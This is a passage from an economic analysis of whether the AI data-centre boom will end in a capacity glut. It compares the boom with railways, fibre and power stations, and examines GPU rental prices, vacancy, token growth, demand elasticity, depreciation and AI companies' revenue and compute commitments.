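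Whether extra capacity stays idle depends on how much demand grows as prices fall. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* gives an unusually clear example in the link between Switzerland's academic network and the United States. Engineers tripled the link's capacity in December 1998 after severe congestion. Traffic spurted briefly and then resumed its usual growth. Over almost five years, traffic grew 88% a year and capacity 165%, so the average share of capacity in use fell by about four-fifths.

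Spare capacity made users' connections faster, so they had not wasted that money, but it did not make traffic grow much faster. If AI use responds as weakly to extra capacity, better chips and software will push the industry towards a surplus. It may respond more strongly, since AI agents can use computing without a person at a keyboard, and a university network is a narrow basis for predicting how much they will use.

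### Power stations

In the 1970s, American utilities planned for fast growth in electricity demand that did not come. Late in the decade, some forecasters expected demand to grow about 6% a year, according to the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, but in the 1980s it grew a little over 2.5% a year. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) collected the utilities' forecasts and had published projections every year since 1974. *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future* (Nelson, Peck and Uhler, 1989) describes how these projections proved too high and how NERC lowered its projected growth rate each year.

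Ten years of 6% growth raises demand by 79%, while ten years of 2.6% growth raises it by 29%. A utility that built for the forecast 6% would have had almost 40% more capacity than it needed, and demand growing at 2.6% would have taken nearly 13 more years to catch up. AI demand is growing much faster, so it would absorb the same percentage surplus sooner.

Utilities avoided much of this glut by cancelling plants. By 1983 they had delayed or cancelled 100 nuclear units, nearly 45% of the commercial capacity they had ordered, after spending about $10 billion on the scrapped projects, according to Power Magazine. Low demand was one reason, along with difficult financing, competition from coal plants, and public opposition that hardened after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. A company that cancels early loses what it has spent but saves the rest. A data-centre company that bought its chips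 last could make similar savings if its orders and leases allowed it to cancel.

The next surplus came from gas-fired plants, which were quick to build. Independent power companies rushed to build them around 2000, and the country added roughly 200 GW over the decade, most of it in the first half. Then gas prices rose and the plants lost money. Mirant and NRG Energy went bankrupt in 2003 and Calpine in 2005. The most efficient gas plants ran at little more than a third of capacity in the mid-2000s and at more than half by 2015, after shale drilling had made gas cheap and coal plants had begun to close.

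Regulators let utilities charge customers for part of the cost of abandoned nuclear plants, whereas shareholders and lenders bore most of the loss on the gas-fired power stations. AI developers today ask both utilities and independent power companies for supply, so either outcome is possible again.

### Peak investment as a share of GDP

People often compare the AI boom with earlier ones by dividing spending by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. The results depend heavily on what goes into the division:

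| Boom | Spending | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1847 | £44 million | UK GDP, £604 million | 7.3% |
| US long-haul fibre, whole boom | about $100 billion | US GDP, about $10 trillion | about 1% |
| US nuclear units scrapped by 1983 | $10 billion | US GDP, about $3.3 trillion | 0.3% |
| AI worldwide, 2026 | $765 billion | US GDP, about $32 trillion | 2.4% |

The railway figure comes from Odlyzko and relies on modern estimates of GDP that were not available in 1847. Campbell and Turner use estimates by the economic historian Brian Mitchell, which give 6.7% for that year. The two series differ by as much as a percentage point in 1848, but both peak in 1847.

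The fibre figure also comes from Odlyzko and is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. It covers several years of building, so the share in any one year was well below 1%, and it excludes local and mobile networks. The nuclear figure covers companies' losses, not their total investment in power stations, which was much larger.

The AI figure comes from a model by Goldman Sachs, a bank with business in this market, which Wang and Chen cite. It divides global spending by American GDP, so it exaggerates the burden on the United States. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so the same spending is about 0.6% of it. Goldman's model projects that spending will reach $1.6 trillion in 2031. If the American economy grows 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, that would be about 3.9% of its GDP, still little more than half the railway peak.

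Comparing single peak years also leaves out how long the assets last. British investors spent £158 million on railways between 1845 and 1850, about 28% of an average year's GDP, and the lines were still there decades later. At 2.4% of GDP a year, AI companies would need more than eleven years to spend as large a share. By then they would have replaced the first servers at least once, so part of the total would have gone on replacing old capacity rather than adding more.

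### How well the comparison fits AI

The AI data-centre boom most resembles earlier booms in why companies build. Railway directors promoted branch lines that they expected to lose money on because a rival's branch would have cost them more. Google uses the same reasoning when it argues that underinvesting is a greater risk than overinvesting. Hogendorn also found signs that telecoms companies expanded to get ahead of their rivals, though mainly through swapped and leased routes.

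Some of today's claims about demand have the same weakness as the 100-day figure. Like UUNET's executives, a forecaster who adds up requests for power, including duplicates, is treating what developers would like to build as what customers will use.

Debt is a less reliable point of comparison. The fibre carriers borrowed heavily and failed quickly when prices fell. The railway boom was funded mostly by shareholders' savings, and investors still lost about two-thirds of the value of their shares. A glut can form without much borrowing, although borrowing makes the collapse faster. Among AI companies, the neoclouds most resemble the fibre carriers, while the hyperscalers are more like the older railways.

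Defenders of the boom point out that the hyperscalers are rich. Their wealth makes a chain of bankruptcies less likely, but it does not protect shareholders. At the end of 1850 the London and North Western Railway had more paid-up capital than the Bank of England, yet a year earlier its shares had been about 55% below their peak, which was a good result by the standards of that market. Rich owners can also afford to keep building after returns have fallen, which would make a surplus larger.

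The current shortage of AI computing is better evidence against the analogy with earlier booms. In 2002, fibre makers were predicting a shortage while the price of what their customers sold was collapsing. Chip prices, by contrast, are soaring now, according to MacCarthy, who expects a glut. That rules out a surplus today, but it is weak evidence about 2030, because railway revenue per mile was also rising in 1845, just before most of the new track opened.

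Physical limits on construction would shrink a surplus if they stopped projects for good, but slow building alone is little protection. Utilities overbuilt nuclear plants partly because construction took so long that they had to order for demand a decade away. Gas-fired power plants took only two or three years to build, and investors overbuilt those too.

The strongest difference from earlier booms is the short life of chips, which would make a glut more expensive. Railway revenue per mile took eleven years to recover, fibre installation took about as long, and gas-fired power stations needed roughly a decade to run steadily. Chips with a six-year life would be worthless before a surplus of that length ended. Investors who lost money on railways and fibre still left the public with track and cheap bandwidth, but a surplus of chips would leave it much less.

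Because chips have a short life, a surplus also shrinks faster once companies stop buying them. Suppose capacity is 150 GW, demand is 100 GW and growing 15% a year, and a sixth of the original chips wear out each year. Demand catches up after about fifteen months. If nothing wore out, as with railway track, it would take almost three years. At the end of a real boom, most chips would be new, so retirements would start later and the surplus would shrink more slowly than in this example.

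### Booms that ended well

Writers who warn of a glut choose booms that ended in one, so their examples cannot show how often that happens. Odlyzko notes that historians seldom mention Britain's railway boom of the 1830s, which was about half the size of the famous one of the 1840s. Share prices collapsed, and at the end of 1841 readers were still writing to the railway papers to ask whether railways could be profitable. But the network grew from 208 miles to 2,044 in the ten years to 1843. Within a couple of years of those letters the lines were paying better dividends, and many people concluded that investors had panicked too soon.

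People rarely mention the American interstate highways, another large programme. They cost about $450 billion in 2009 dollars, or 3% of that year's GDP. Government paid for them over 35 years, so private competition could not have produced a glut.

Lesser-known booms can end badly too. Britain's railway boom of the 1860s added about as much mileage as that of the 1840s, and *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) compares its hidden financing to the practices behind the 2008 crisis. Studies that collect many booms before looking at how they ended provide better evidence. One that Wang and Chen cite found that after a sharp rise in an industry's share prices, a crash becomes more likely, but average returns are not necessarily lower. That study measured share prices, not whether anyone used the capacity.

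The 1830s boom also misled investors in the 1840s. They remembered that the pessimists had been wrong and that shareholders who held on had done well. Odlyzko blames this memory for much of what followed. When share prices fell after 1845, investors took the fall for another passing panic and kept paying for construction.

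## Prices, vacancy and use of existing capacity

Rental prices are the most direct test of whether AI computing is scarce today, because companies pay for every hour they rent a chip. Requests for power are weaker evidence because a developer can ask five utilities for the same power at little cost. New sites take years to build, so changes in demand affect rents first.

A surplus of chips can also show up as low rents even when data centres are full, because owners keep chips running at any rent that covers electricity and upkeep. That minimum rent is very low for an H100. With its share of cooling and networking, the chip draws about 1.66 kW, which costs 13 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

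### The rent of an H100

Companies have rented out Nvidia's H100 since 2023, which gives it the longest useful price record of any modern AI chip. The best-known figures come from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells market data and helps AI companies find chips to rent. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an index that combines hourly prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds and online marketplaces with a survey of contract prices. The index gives hyperscalers more weight and excludes implausible price jumps. SemiAnalysis lists one-year contract prices separately, as the range that covers the middle half of the market.

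| H100, dollars per chip per hour | Composite index | One-year contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | 2.65–3.30 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.91 | 1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.34 | 1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | 2.00–2.70 |

The composite index fell 57% between late 2023 and October 2025. Many new providers had entered the market, and most observers expected Nvidia's Blackwell chips to make the H100 obsolete. TrendForce, citing the Financial Times, reports that smaller companies cut their prices in 2025 while Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle mostly did not. By late 2024 Eugene Cheah, who runs the AI company Featherless AI, was already describing a burst bubble in the subtitle of his essay *$2 H100s*.

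Prices then began to rise, but the composite index did not reflect this. Between October 2025 and March 2026 the middle of the one-year range rose from $1.70 to $2.35, or 38%, while the composite fell by four cents. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* explains why posted prices are slow to react. Providers that rent chips on demand usually hold their price steady as the number of customers varies, and change it only when nearly all their machines are in use or too many are empty. From February they were sold out, so new customers could not rent at the posted price. Most rental business is done under negotiated contracts of six months or more, whose prices seldom appear online.

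SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to AI agents, video generation and the spread of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Supply also played a part, because memory had become so expensive that server makers raised their prices and some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters. The firm also found customers renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, some for four years, through 2028. The H100 came out in 2022, so renewals through 2028 support the six-year life that many owners assume in their accounts. However, SemiAnalysis earns money from this market, and its evidence is a set of examples.

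Indexes of GPU cloud prices are more reliable for the direction of prices than for their level. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025), a post on a hardware installer's blog, quotes a Silicon Data index that fell 23%, from $3.06 in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025. The SemiAnalysis composite fell 25% over roughly the same months, but from a starting point almost 50% higher.

Even the direction of H100 rental prices can be unclear over a few weeks. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that the hourly price on Ornn, a trading platform for computing, rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to early September. By mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of neocloud transactions stood at $2.74 while the median advertised price was $3.53. An H100 therefore cost around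 $3 an hour in autumn 2026, roughly the same as a year before. That is a sign of shortage, because a four-year-old chip with two newer generations above it would normally get cheaper.

### Newer chips, and the cuts of November 2026

Rents for newer chips rose much faster. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracked posted prices at 75 providers, and the median for the newest group rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Part of that rise reflects more expensive chips joining the group. Few clouds offered Nvidia's B200 and B300 in October 2024, and the group also includes a gaming card that went on sale in 2025. Price increases by individual sellers are clearer evidence. *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026) reported that Nebius, a neocloud, raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia chips by 17–21% from 1 October.

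Some rents began to fall within weeks. SpaceX, which rents out Nvidia chips from its data centres around Memphis, cut the price of small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour per chip to $10–12. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, notes that large customers such as Anthropic and Google already paid about that much, so smaller customers had been paying a premium for scarcity. Anthropic also chose not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips, and SpaceX offered them to new tenants at about $5 when the going rate was $6.53. On Ornn, the rent for a B300 fell 24% from mid-October, and the rent for an H200 fell 16% from early November.

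Rents on long contracts fell further. On 30 November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), a summary by the Chinese news service 财联社 (Cailianshe), reported that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped 30–40% in a few weeks. Cheah, who had written about the 2024 slump, said he had just leased B200s and B300s for three to five years at 20% below October's average.

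These cuts started from a very high level. Ornn's H200 price was $4.56 in early September, so even the $5 SpaceX wanted for Anthropic's old chips would have looked expensive then. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, confirmed the cut but said rents for the large clusters used to train models were still rising. By the end of November the shortage had eased, but short-term rents did not yet show a surplus.

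财联社 lists two causes. New American export rules stopped Chinese companies from using advanced chips in foreign data centres, which left more chips for American customers. Borrowing had also become more expensive, and a lack of finished data centres had cooled demand for new chips. The lack of data centres explains unsold servers better than it explains falling rents. If buildings and power are scarce, a server in a warehouse is worth less, but a chip already running should be worth more. Multi-year rents are more likely falling because tenants expect chips to be plentiful later. Parekh cites a JPMorgan estimate that makers will ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026.

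### What long contracts imply about later years

High rents today could be followed by a glut within three years, because they reflect only current demand and the current supply of chips. Prices in longer contracts are better evidence about the future, since both sides have to estimate what a chip will be worth in year four. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what customers pay for a megawatt of AI capacity under contracts of different lengths.

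| Commitment | Dollars per megawatt per year |
|---|---|
| Three to six months (CoreWeave) | about 40 million |
| 90 days' notice after a first period (SpaceX, estimated by HSBC) | 22–50 million |
| Three years (IREN) | over 20 million |
| Five years (three sets of contracts) | 9.7–18.7 million |
| *Cost of building, spread over five years* | *8.6–11.4 million* |

Forty million dollars per megawatt per year works out at $8–10 an hour for each Blackwell chip, depending on whether the megawatt means IT load or total power. It matches the $40 billion a year that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says a gigawatt can earn, so his figure is a short-term price.

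The most expensive of the five-year contracts, between Nvidia and the neocloud IREN, is worth about $18.5 million a year, or $92.5 million in total. If the first year would fetch $40 million on a short lease, the other four are worth roughly $13 million each on average. That is a third of today's short-lease rent and only a little more than the building cost.

The lower prices on five-year contracts probably make the expected fall in rents look too steep. Tenants who commit for five years get a discount because they reduce the owner's risk, and SemiAnalysis points out that neoclouds like long contracts because banks will lend against them. Some of the contracts are also old. Microsoft signed its five-year deal with IREN, the cheapest in the table, in November 2025, when H100 rents were near their lowest. Still, few people in this market seem to expect today's prices to last.

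### Vacancy and rationing

Property surveys measure a different layer of capacity, the powered building. The property firm CBRE reported a record low vacancy rate of 1.6% in the main North American markets in the first half of 2025, when tenants had already leased about three-quarters of the space under construction. *Reports: Data Center Expansion Finds Its Contours* (Vincent, 2026), a summary of new research by the property firm JLL and others, found that demand and construction were still accelerating a year later, which suggests the market had not loosened.

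Vacancy figures are good evidence that landlords have few spare halls to let, but weaker evidence about how much the occupied halls are used. A hall counts as occupied once a tenant signs the lease, even if the chips have not arrived, and the surveys mostly leave out the sites that hyperscalers build for themselves. ITPro's *Analysts ponder whether big tech is 'overbuilding' as AI infrastructure projects accelerate* reports McKinsey's argument in favour of the boom, that companies increasingly build for customers who have already signed. These contracts protect the builder, but they move the risk of a glut to the customer rather than removing it.

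In early 2026 sellers also rationed capacity. CoreWeave raised its prices by 20% and lengthened its minimum contract from one year to three. When SemiAnalysis tried to find 64 older Nvidia chips, half the providers it asked had none. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said the company was giving up projects for lack of computing capacity. Anthropic limited one new model to about forty organisations, partly to save capacity and partly for security reasons, so that case is less clear evidence of a shortage.

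Companies that sell computing or raise money to buy it gain from talk of a shortage. Their statements deserve more weight when the company gives up revenue, as it does when it turns away a customer. SpaceX's price cut also deserves weight, because companies that rent out computing do not gain by advertising that prices are falling.

### Signs of slack

In February 2025 analysts at the bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts of American data centres. A month later they said it had abandoned about 2 gigawatts of projects in the United States and Europe over the previous six months. They thought Microsoft had more capacity coming than its forecasts required, partly because it had decided not to take on some of OpenAI's training work. Microsoft answered that it might "strategically pace or adjust" its building in some areas but would keep growing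 in every region.

According to the same analysts, Google and Meta took over some of the space, and by the following winter customers were struggling to rent chips from the hyperscalers at all. Many investors had read the withdrawals as an early sign that the boom was ending, but one company's change of plan was a poor guide to the market. The episode also showed that a hyperscaler can abandon a large amount of capacity quickly if it has not yet ordered the chips.

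By November 2025 Microsoft had chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in because it lacked powered buildings close enough to the grid, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a podcast interview. Chips left idle for lack of power make the shortage of running chips worse.

Some tenants also have unused capacity. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported on 3 December 2026 that brokers saw AI start-ups quietly trying to sublet. Faisal (2026), in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*, adds from that newsletter that the start-ups had signed long contracts when chips were scarce and keep paying after a training run ends. One well-known company was reselling computing even though it earned tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business. Faisal sees this as an early sign that the industry has overshot.

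Subletting may be a sign of excess capacity, but tenants were also subletting in March, at the height of the shortage, when SemiAnalysis compared them to people letting out flats during the Monaco Grand Prix. Subletting shows that some companies booked more than they needed, as Lee and colleagues' model of orders in a shortage would predict. The price subtenants pay shows whether the market as a whole has too much capacity, and that price was lower in November than in March.

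Low utilisation is another kind of slack. If better scheduling raised an AI company's use of a shared cluster from 35%, the middle of the range that interface found, to 70%, the cluster's useful output would double without any new chips. That would take years of engineering, and no operator can run at 100%, because customers want answers at the same hours of the day.

### China's idle computing centres

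China has the clearest case of overbuilt AI data centres. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that Chinese companies and local governments had announced more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024, and that at least 150 were finished by the end of 2024. Chinese media estimated that up to 80% of the new capacity was unused. In July 2025, Reuters reported utilisation of 20–30%.

Chinese local officials wanted a new source of growth after the property slump, and the central government had made AI infrastructure a priority. Many of the builders had no experience in the data-centre business, and some mainly wanted cheap land, loans or subsidised electricity. They put centres in remote western provinces, where power is cheap, and designed them for training models. Then demand moved to running models for users, which works better close to cities, and several smaller Chinese developers gave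 up training their own models.

The government responded by reviewing projects nationwide. Reuters reported that more than a hundred cancellations followed over eighteen months, compared with eleven in all of 2023. The government also began work on a national network that would let idle data centres sell computing power to customers elsewhere.

Chinese AI companies were short of computing power even during the glut. Many rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia until the new American rules of autumn 2026, which suggests that the idle centres at home could not do the same work. China had a glut of badly located data centres with unsuitable chips and a shortage of good ones. The same failure is less likely in America, where builders mostly have a tenant before they start and buy better chips. Remote location is a closer parallel, because American developers are also building wherever they can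 find power.

### Counting tokens

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads or writes, on average a little less than a word. Google publishes the longest series of token counts of any large company. It processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024, 480 trillion in May 2025 and 1.3 quadrillion by October 2025. MacCarthy reports that the figure was over 3.2 quadrillion by May 2026.

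That is a 330-fold increase in two years. Usage grew about fifty-fold in the first year and less than seven-fold in the second, so its doubling time rose from about two months to more than four. Growth slows like this for almost any new product, and seven-fold growth in a year is still far faster than anyone can build data centres. But a planner who projected the first year's growth forward would have overestimated usage by a factor of seven within a year.

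Token counts are a poor measure of value. Google's total includes the AI summaries that appear above search results, which users did not ask for. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens the user never reads, and an agent may read the same file many times. A token from a small model can cost a tiny fraction of one from a large model. SemiAnalysis said it paid about $5 per million tokens for its own use. MacCarthy cites an estimate that the world processes 438.6 trillion tokens a day, which at that price would be worth $800 billion a year. He also cites an estimate that consumers will spend about $40 billion on AI this year. Even with business customers added, the total is far below $800 billion, so most tokens must sell for very little or nothing.

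Business spending is more informative. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, spoke to Ara Kharazian, the lead economist at Ramp. Ramp handles company cards and expenses, so it can see what its customers pay AI firms. Use is still surging, but spending growth has slowed sharply, especially among the companies that use AI most, because they can now do much of the work with a fairly cheap model. Ramp's customers are probably more technical than the average American business, so their spending is a fair early indicator but does not represent American businesses as a whole.

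### Does cheaper computing raise or lower demand?

Whether efficiency fills data centres or empties them depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed in the nineteenth century that more efficient use of coal led Britain to burn more of it. For AI the condition is easy to write down. Suppose engineers cut the computing behind each token by a factor *g* and pass on the whole saving, and suppose a 1% price cut raises use by about *ε*%. Then

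computing needed afterwards ÷ computing needed before = g^(ε − 1)

If the computing per token halves and *ε* is 1.5, customers use 2.8 times as many tokens, and demand for computing rises 41%. If *ε* is 0.5, they use 1.4 times as many, and demand for computing falls 29%. If *ε* is 1, customers spend as much as before, and demand for computing doesn't change.

In January 2025, investors publicly debated whether more efficient AI would reduce demand for computing capacity. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones, and had reported that the final training run of the model R1 was built on cost under $6 million. On 27 January, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded by citing the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more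 efficiently increases total consumption of it.

The H100 composite index fell another 15% between the end of 2024 and the middle of 2025, and one-year rents kept falling until October. Rents then rose, and SemiAnalysis names the adoption of open-weight models like DeepSeek's as one of the first signs of the new demand. *Inference Market (and Micro) Structure*, an analysis by the investment firm Galaxy, reports that OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, was handling 125 times as many tokens as in January 2025. Open models made up 75% of the volume, up from 27%.

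Those figures are not enough to determine *ε*, because OpenRouter is one growing company and models also became much better over those months. An agent that can finish a day's programming work would have attracted customers even at the old price. Galaxy's version of the argument is that token use keeps compounding even if budgets stay flat, but flat budgets mean an *ε* of one, and customers who spend the same total cannot pay for twice as many chips at the same rent.

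From late August to late November 2026, B200 rents rose 48% while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%, according to Parekh. Phillips concludes that the industry's costs increasingly exceed what it can charge. That follows only if chips produce about as many tokens per hour as before, but better software keeps raising that number. For margins to stay the same, each chip would have had to produce 2.9 times as many tokens per hour by the end of those three months. Software is unlikely to have improved output that much so quickly, so Phillips is probably right that margins shrank.

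Phillips blames a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic as well as cheap open models. When engineers make tokens cheaper to produce, each token needs less computing. When a company instead accepts a lower margin, each token needs as much computing as before and customers buy more tokens, so demand for chips rises whatever *ε* is. Lower margins may explain some of the 2026 shortage. If a service costs $10 to provide and sells for $5, and *ε* is one, raising the price to $10 would halve its use.

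## Company accounts: does revenue cover the cost?

A data centre can rent out every chip and still lose money, because the rent also has to repay the cost of building it. The usual check is to turn that cost into a fixed yearly charge, as a bank does with a mortgage:

annual charge = K × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

*K* is the cost, *r* is the yearly return investors require and *n* is the number of years the asset earns money. An owner who collects the charge every year for *n* years recovers the cost plus the required return.

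Suppose a one-gigawatt site needs $35 billion of chips that last five years and $15 billion of buildings that last 20, and investors want a 10% annual return. Including that return, the chips cost $9.2 billion a year and the buildings $1.8 billion. Electricity at full power costs about $0.6 billion a year at $70 per megawatt-hour. The site must earn about $11.6 billion a year to cover these costs.

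Reported costs for 2026 give the same total, but more of the money goes into equipment, which wears out quickly. According to Parekh, the chief executive of Nebius expects 5 GW to need roughly $250 billion, or $50 billion per gigawatt. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts chips and other equipment at around 80% of a data centre's cost. With that split, a one-gigawatt site has $40 billion of equipment and $10 billion of everything else, and must earn $12.3 billion a year.

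The next table shows how that answer changes with the equipment's lifespan and the share of hours the owner sells. It assumes 460,000 Blackwell chips per gigawatt, as in the earlier estimate.

| Equipment life | Revenue needed per year | Rent per chip-hour, all hours sold | 80% sold | 60% sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $17.9 billion | $4.44 | $5.54 | $7.39 |
| 4 years | $14.4 billion | $3.58 | $4.47 | $5.96 |
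| 5 years | $12.3 billion | $3.06 | $3.83 | $5.10 |
| 6 years | $11.0 billion | $2.72 | $3.40 | $4.54 |

The median posted rent for the newest chips in November 2026, $5.45, covers the cost in nine of the twelve cases. But the owner must earn that rent every year of the equipment's life, and the prices of long contracts suggest that few people expect this. Five-year contracts pay $9.7–18.7 billion per gigawatt per year. The cheapest, which Microsoft signed before server makers raised their prices, falls about a fifth short of $12.3 billion.

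The calculation also gives a minimum, because it omits staff, repairs, taxes and the interest that builds up during construction. If the builder spends its money an average of one year before opening, the site needs another $1.2 billion a year.

### What AI customers pay

The $765 billion that Goldman Sachs estimates will be invested in AI in 2026 would buy about 15 GW at these prices. Once running, that capacity would need to earn about $190 billion a year.

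The two largest AI developers are growing quickly, but not by that much. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the second, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) reports that this was about 2.6 times its revenue a year earlier. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17.0 billion over the same year. The two companies' combined annualised revenue rose from about $21 billion to $108 billion.

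Only part of that reaches data-centre owners. In *Anthropic, Amended*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates that Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing in the third quarter. If the same share applied to both companies, about $50 billion of their $87 billion increase would go towards computing, a little over a quarter of what one year's investment requires.

This comparison is rough. Google and Meta use many of their chips for search, advertising and their own AI products, so other revenue also has to count. OpenAI, by contrast, had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*), so investors are paying some of its computing bill.

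Adding cloud revenue on top would count some of the money twice. When a company buys Anthropic's models through Amazon, Anthropic records the whole sale as revenue, then pays Amazon for computing, and Amazon records that payment as revenue too. Microsoft's Azure revenue grew 48% to $33.2 billion in the September quarter, an increase of about $43 billion at an annual rate. That increase came from both AI developers and ordinary cloud customers, and the headline figure does not separate them.

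Even the developers' figures are hard to compare. OpenAI counts only its own share of some sales that partners make. In October it gave investors an annualised revenue figure of about $50 billion, down $20 billion from a month earlier. Axios reported that the higher figure had counted partners' sales in full, as Anthropic does. If so, OpenAI lost no business, although Landymore writes that the lower figure was widely seen as an admission of weakness. Part of Anthropic's lead would also come from its accounting.

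Growth has slowed at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, after rising 144% in the second (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The increase in dollars also fell, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Cape Fear Advisors projects revenue of $81.7 billion over the next four quarters if the slowdown continues and $193.6 billion if growth keeps its third-quarter pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*).

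Much of the computing also goes into future models. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts Anthropic's cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or 15 cents per dollar of revenue. The company spent at least three times as much on developing models. If it stopped developing them, it could make a large profit for a while, but customers would probably move to a rival's better model. Whether revenue covers the cost therefore depends on whether research counts as optional or as a cost of staying in business.

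### Published estimates of the gap

Other estimates of the revenue AI needs range from $600 billion to $2 trillion a year, mainly because their methods differ. In 2024 David Cahn of the venture-capital firm Sequoia doubled Nvidia's annualised data-centre sales, assuming that chips are half the cost of a data centre. He then doubled the result to leave whoever uses the computing a 50% gross margin, reaching $600 billion.

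Bain, a consulting firm, estimated in its 2025 technology report that the industry would need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030. It expected the industry to invest $500 billion a year and assumed that cloud companies can sustain investment of about a quarter of their revenue. It estimated that revenue would fall $800 billion short, even if customers put their savings from AI into buying more computing. In autumn 2025, JPMorgan estimated that the industry would need $650 billion in revenue a year, indefinitely, to earn a 10% return on AI investment through 2030.

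The annual-charge formula implies that five years of investment at $500 billion a year would need about $620 billion of yearly revenue, which is close to JPMorgan's figure. Bain's target is more than three times as high because its ratio describes whole companies, which also pay programmers and salespeople and expect a profit on their work. The $620 billion figure is the better test of whether data centres pay for themselves, and Bain's is closer to what customers would have to spend in total.

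Investment already exceeds what Bain assumed. Five years of investment at the 2026 rate would require about $940 billion in annual revenue, almost nine times the current combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Their combined revenue grew fivefold in the past year, so it could reach that level by the early 2030s, but only with years of fast growth that neither company promises.

### How long should a chip last in the accounts?

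Depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over its assumed life. The four largest hyperscalers expect to spend about $730 billion in 2026. If they spend 65% of that on equipment, as Alphabet does, depreciation adds $79 billion a year to their reported costs over a six-year life, or $158 billion a year over a three-year life.

Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, argued in November 2025 that the longer server lives are unrealistic because Nvidia brings out new chips every year or two. He estimated that the big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia answered that its customers use chips for four to six years, and that A100 chips from 2020 were still heavily used. The technology companies also disagree with each other. In 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers from six years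 to five because of the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half.

Burry's critics can point out that old chips still work when faster ones appear. But the research firm BloombergNEF suggests that where power is scarce, operators could remove older chips to make room for Nvidia's latest, as Bryant (2026) reports in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*.

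Whether it pays to replace an H100 with a Blackwell chip depends on what each earns per kilowatt-hour. An H100 rents for about $3 an hour and draws 1.66 kW with its share of cooling and networking, so it earns $1.81 per kilowatt-hour. A Blackwell chip rents for $5.45 an hour, but buying it with its share of the other equipment costs $87,000, or $2.62 an hour when spread over five years at 10%. That leaves $2.83 an hour, or $1.30 per kilowatt-hour at a draw of 2.17 kW.

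At these rents, the owner should keep the H100. Replacing it would pay only if its rent fell below about $2.20. One-year H100 contracts were cheaper than that in autumn 2025, although newer chips also rented for less then. The current evidence that chips stay useful for six years comes from a period of shortage. In a glut, rents for older chips would probably fall first, and companies would have to write off the chips' remaining cost just as revenue fell short of expectations.

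### Anthropic's commitments

AI developers rent most of their computing, so their contracts show who will pay if revenue falls short. Anthropic's contracts are the best documented, because it published a prospectus before selling shares to the public in November 2026.

The total in that prospectus was $518 billion in a confidential September draft, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). It rose to about $895.4 billion in the amended version of 2 November. Anthropic had signed more deals by then, and the larger figure also includes leases of chips and buildings. Reports published between the two versions gave totals from $542 billion to $750 billion, depending on which leases they counted.

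The money falls due over almost 20 years. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) gives the schedule:

| Period | Payments due |
|---|---|
| To September 2027 | $69.8 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7 billion |
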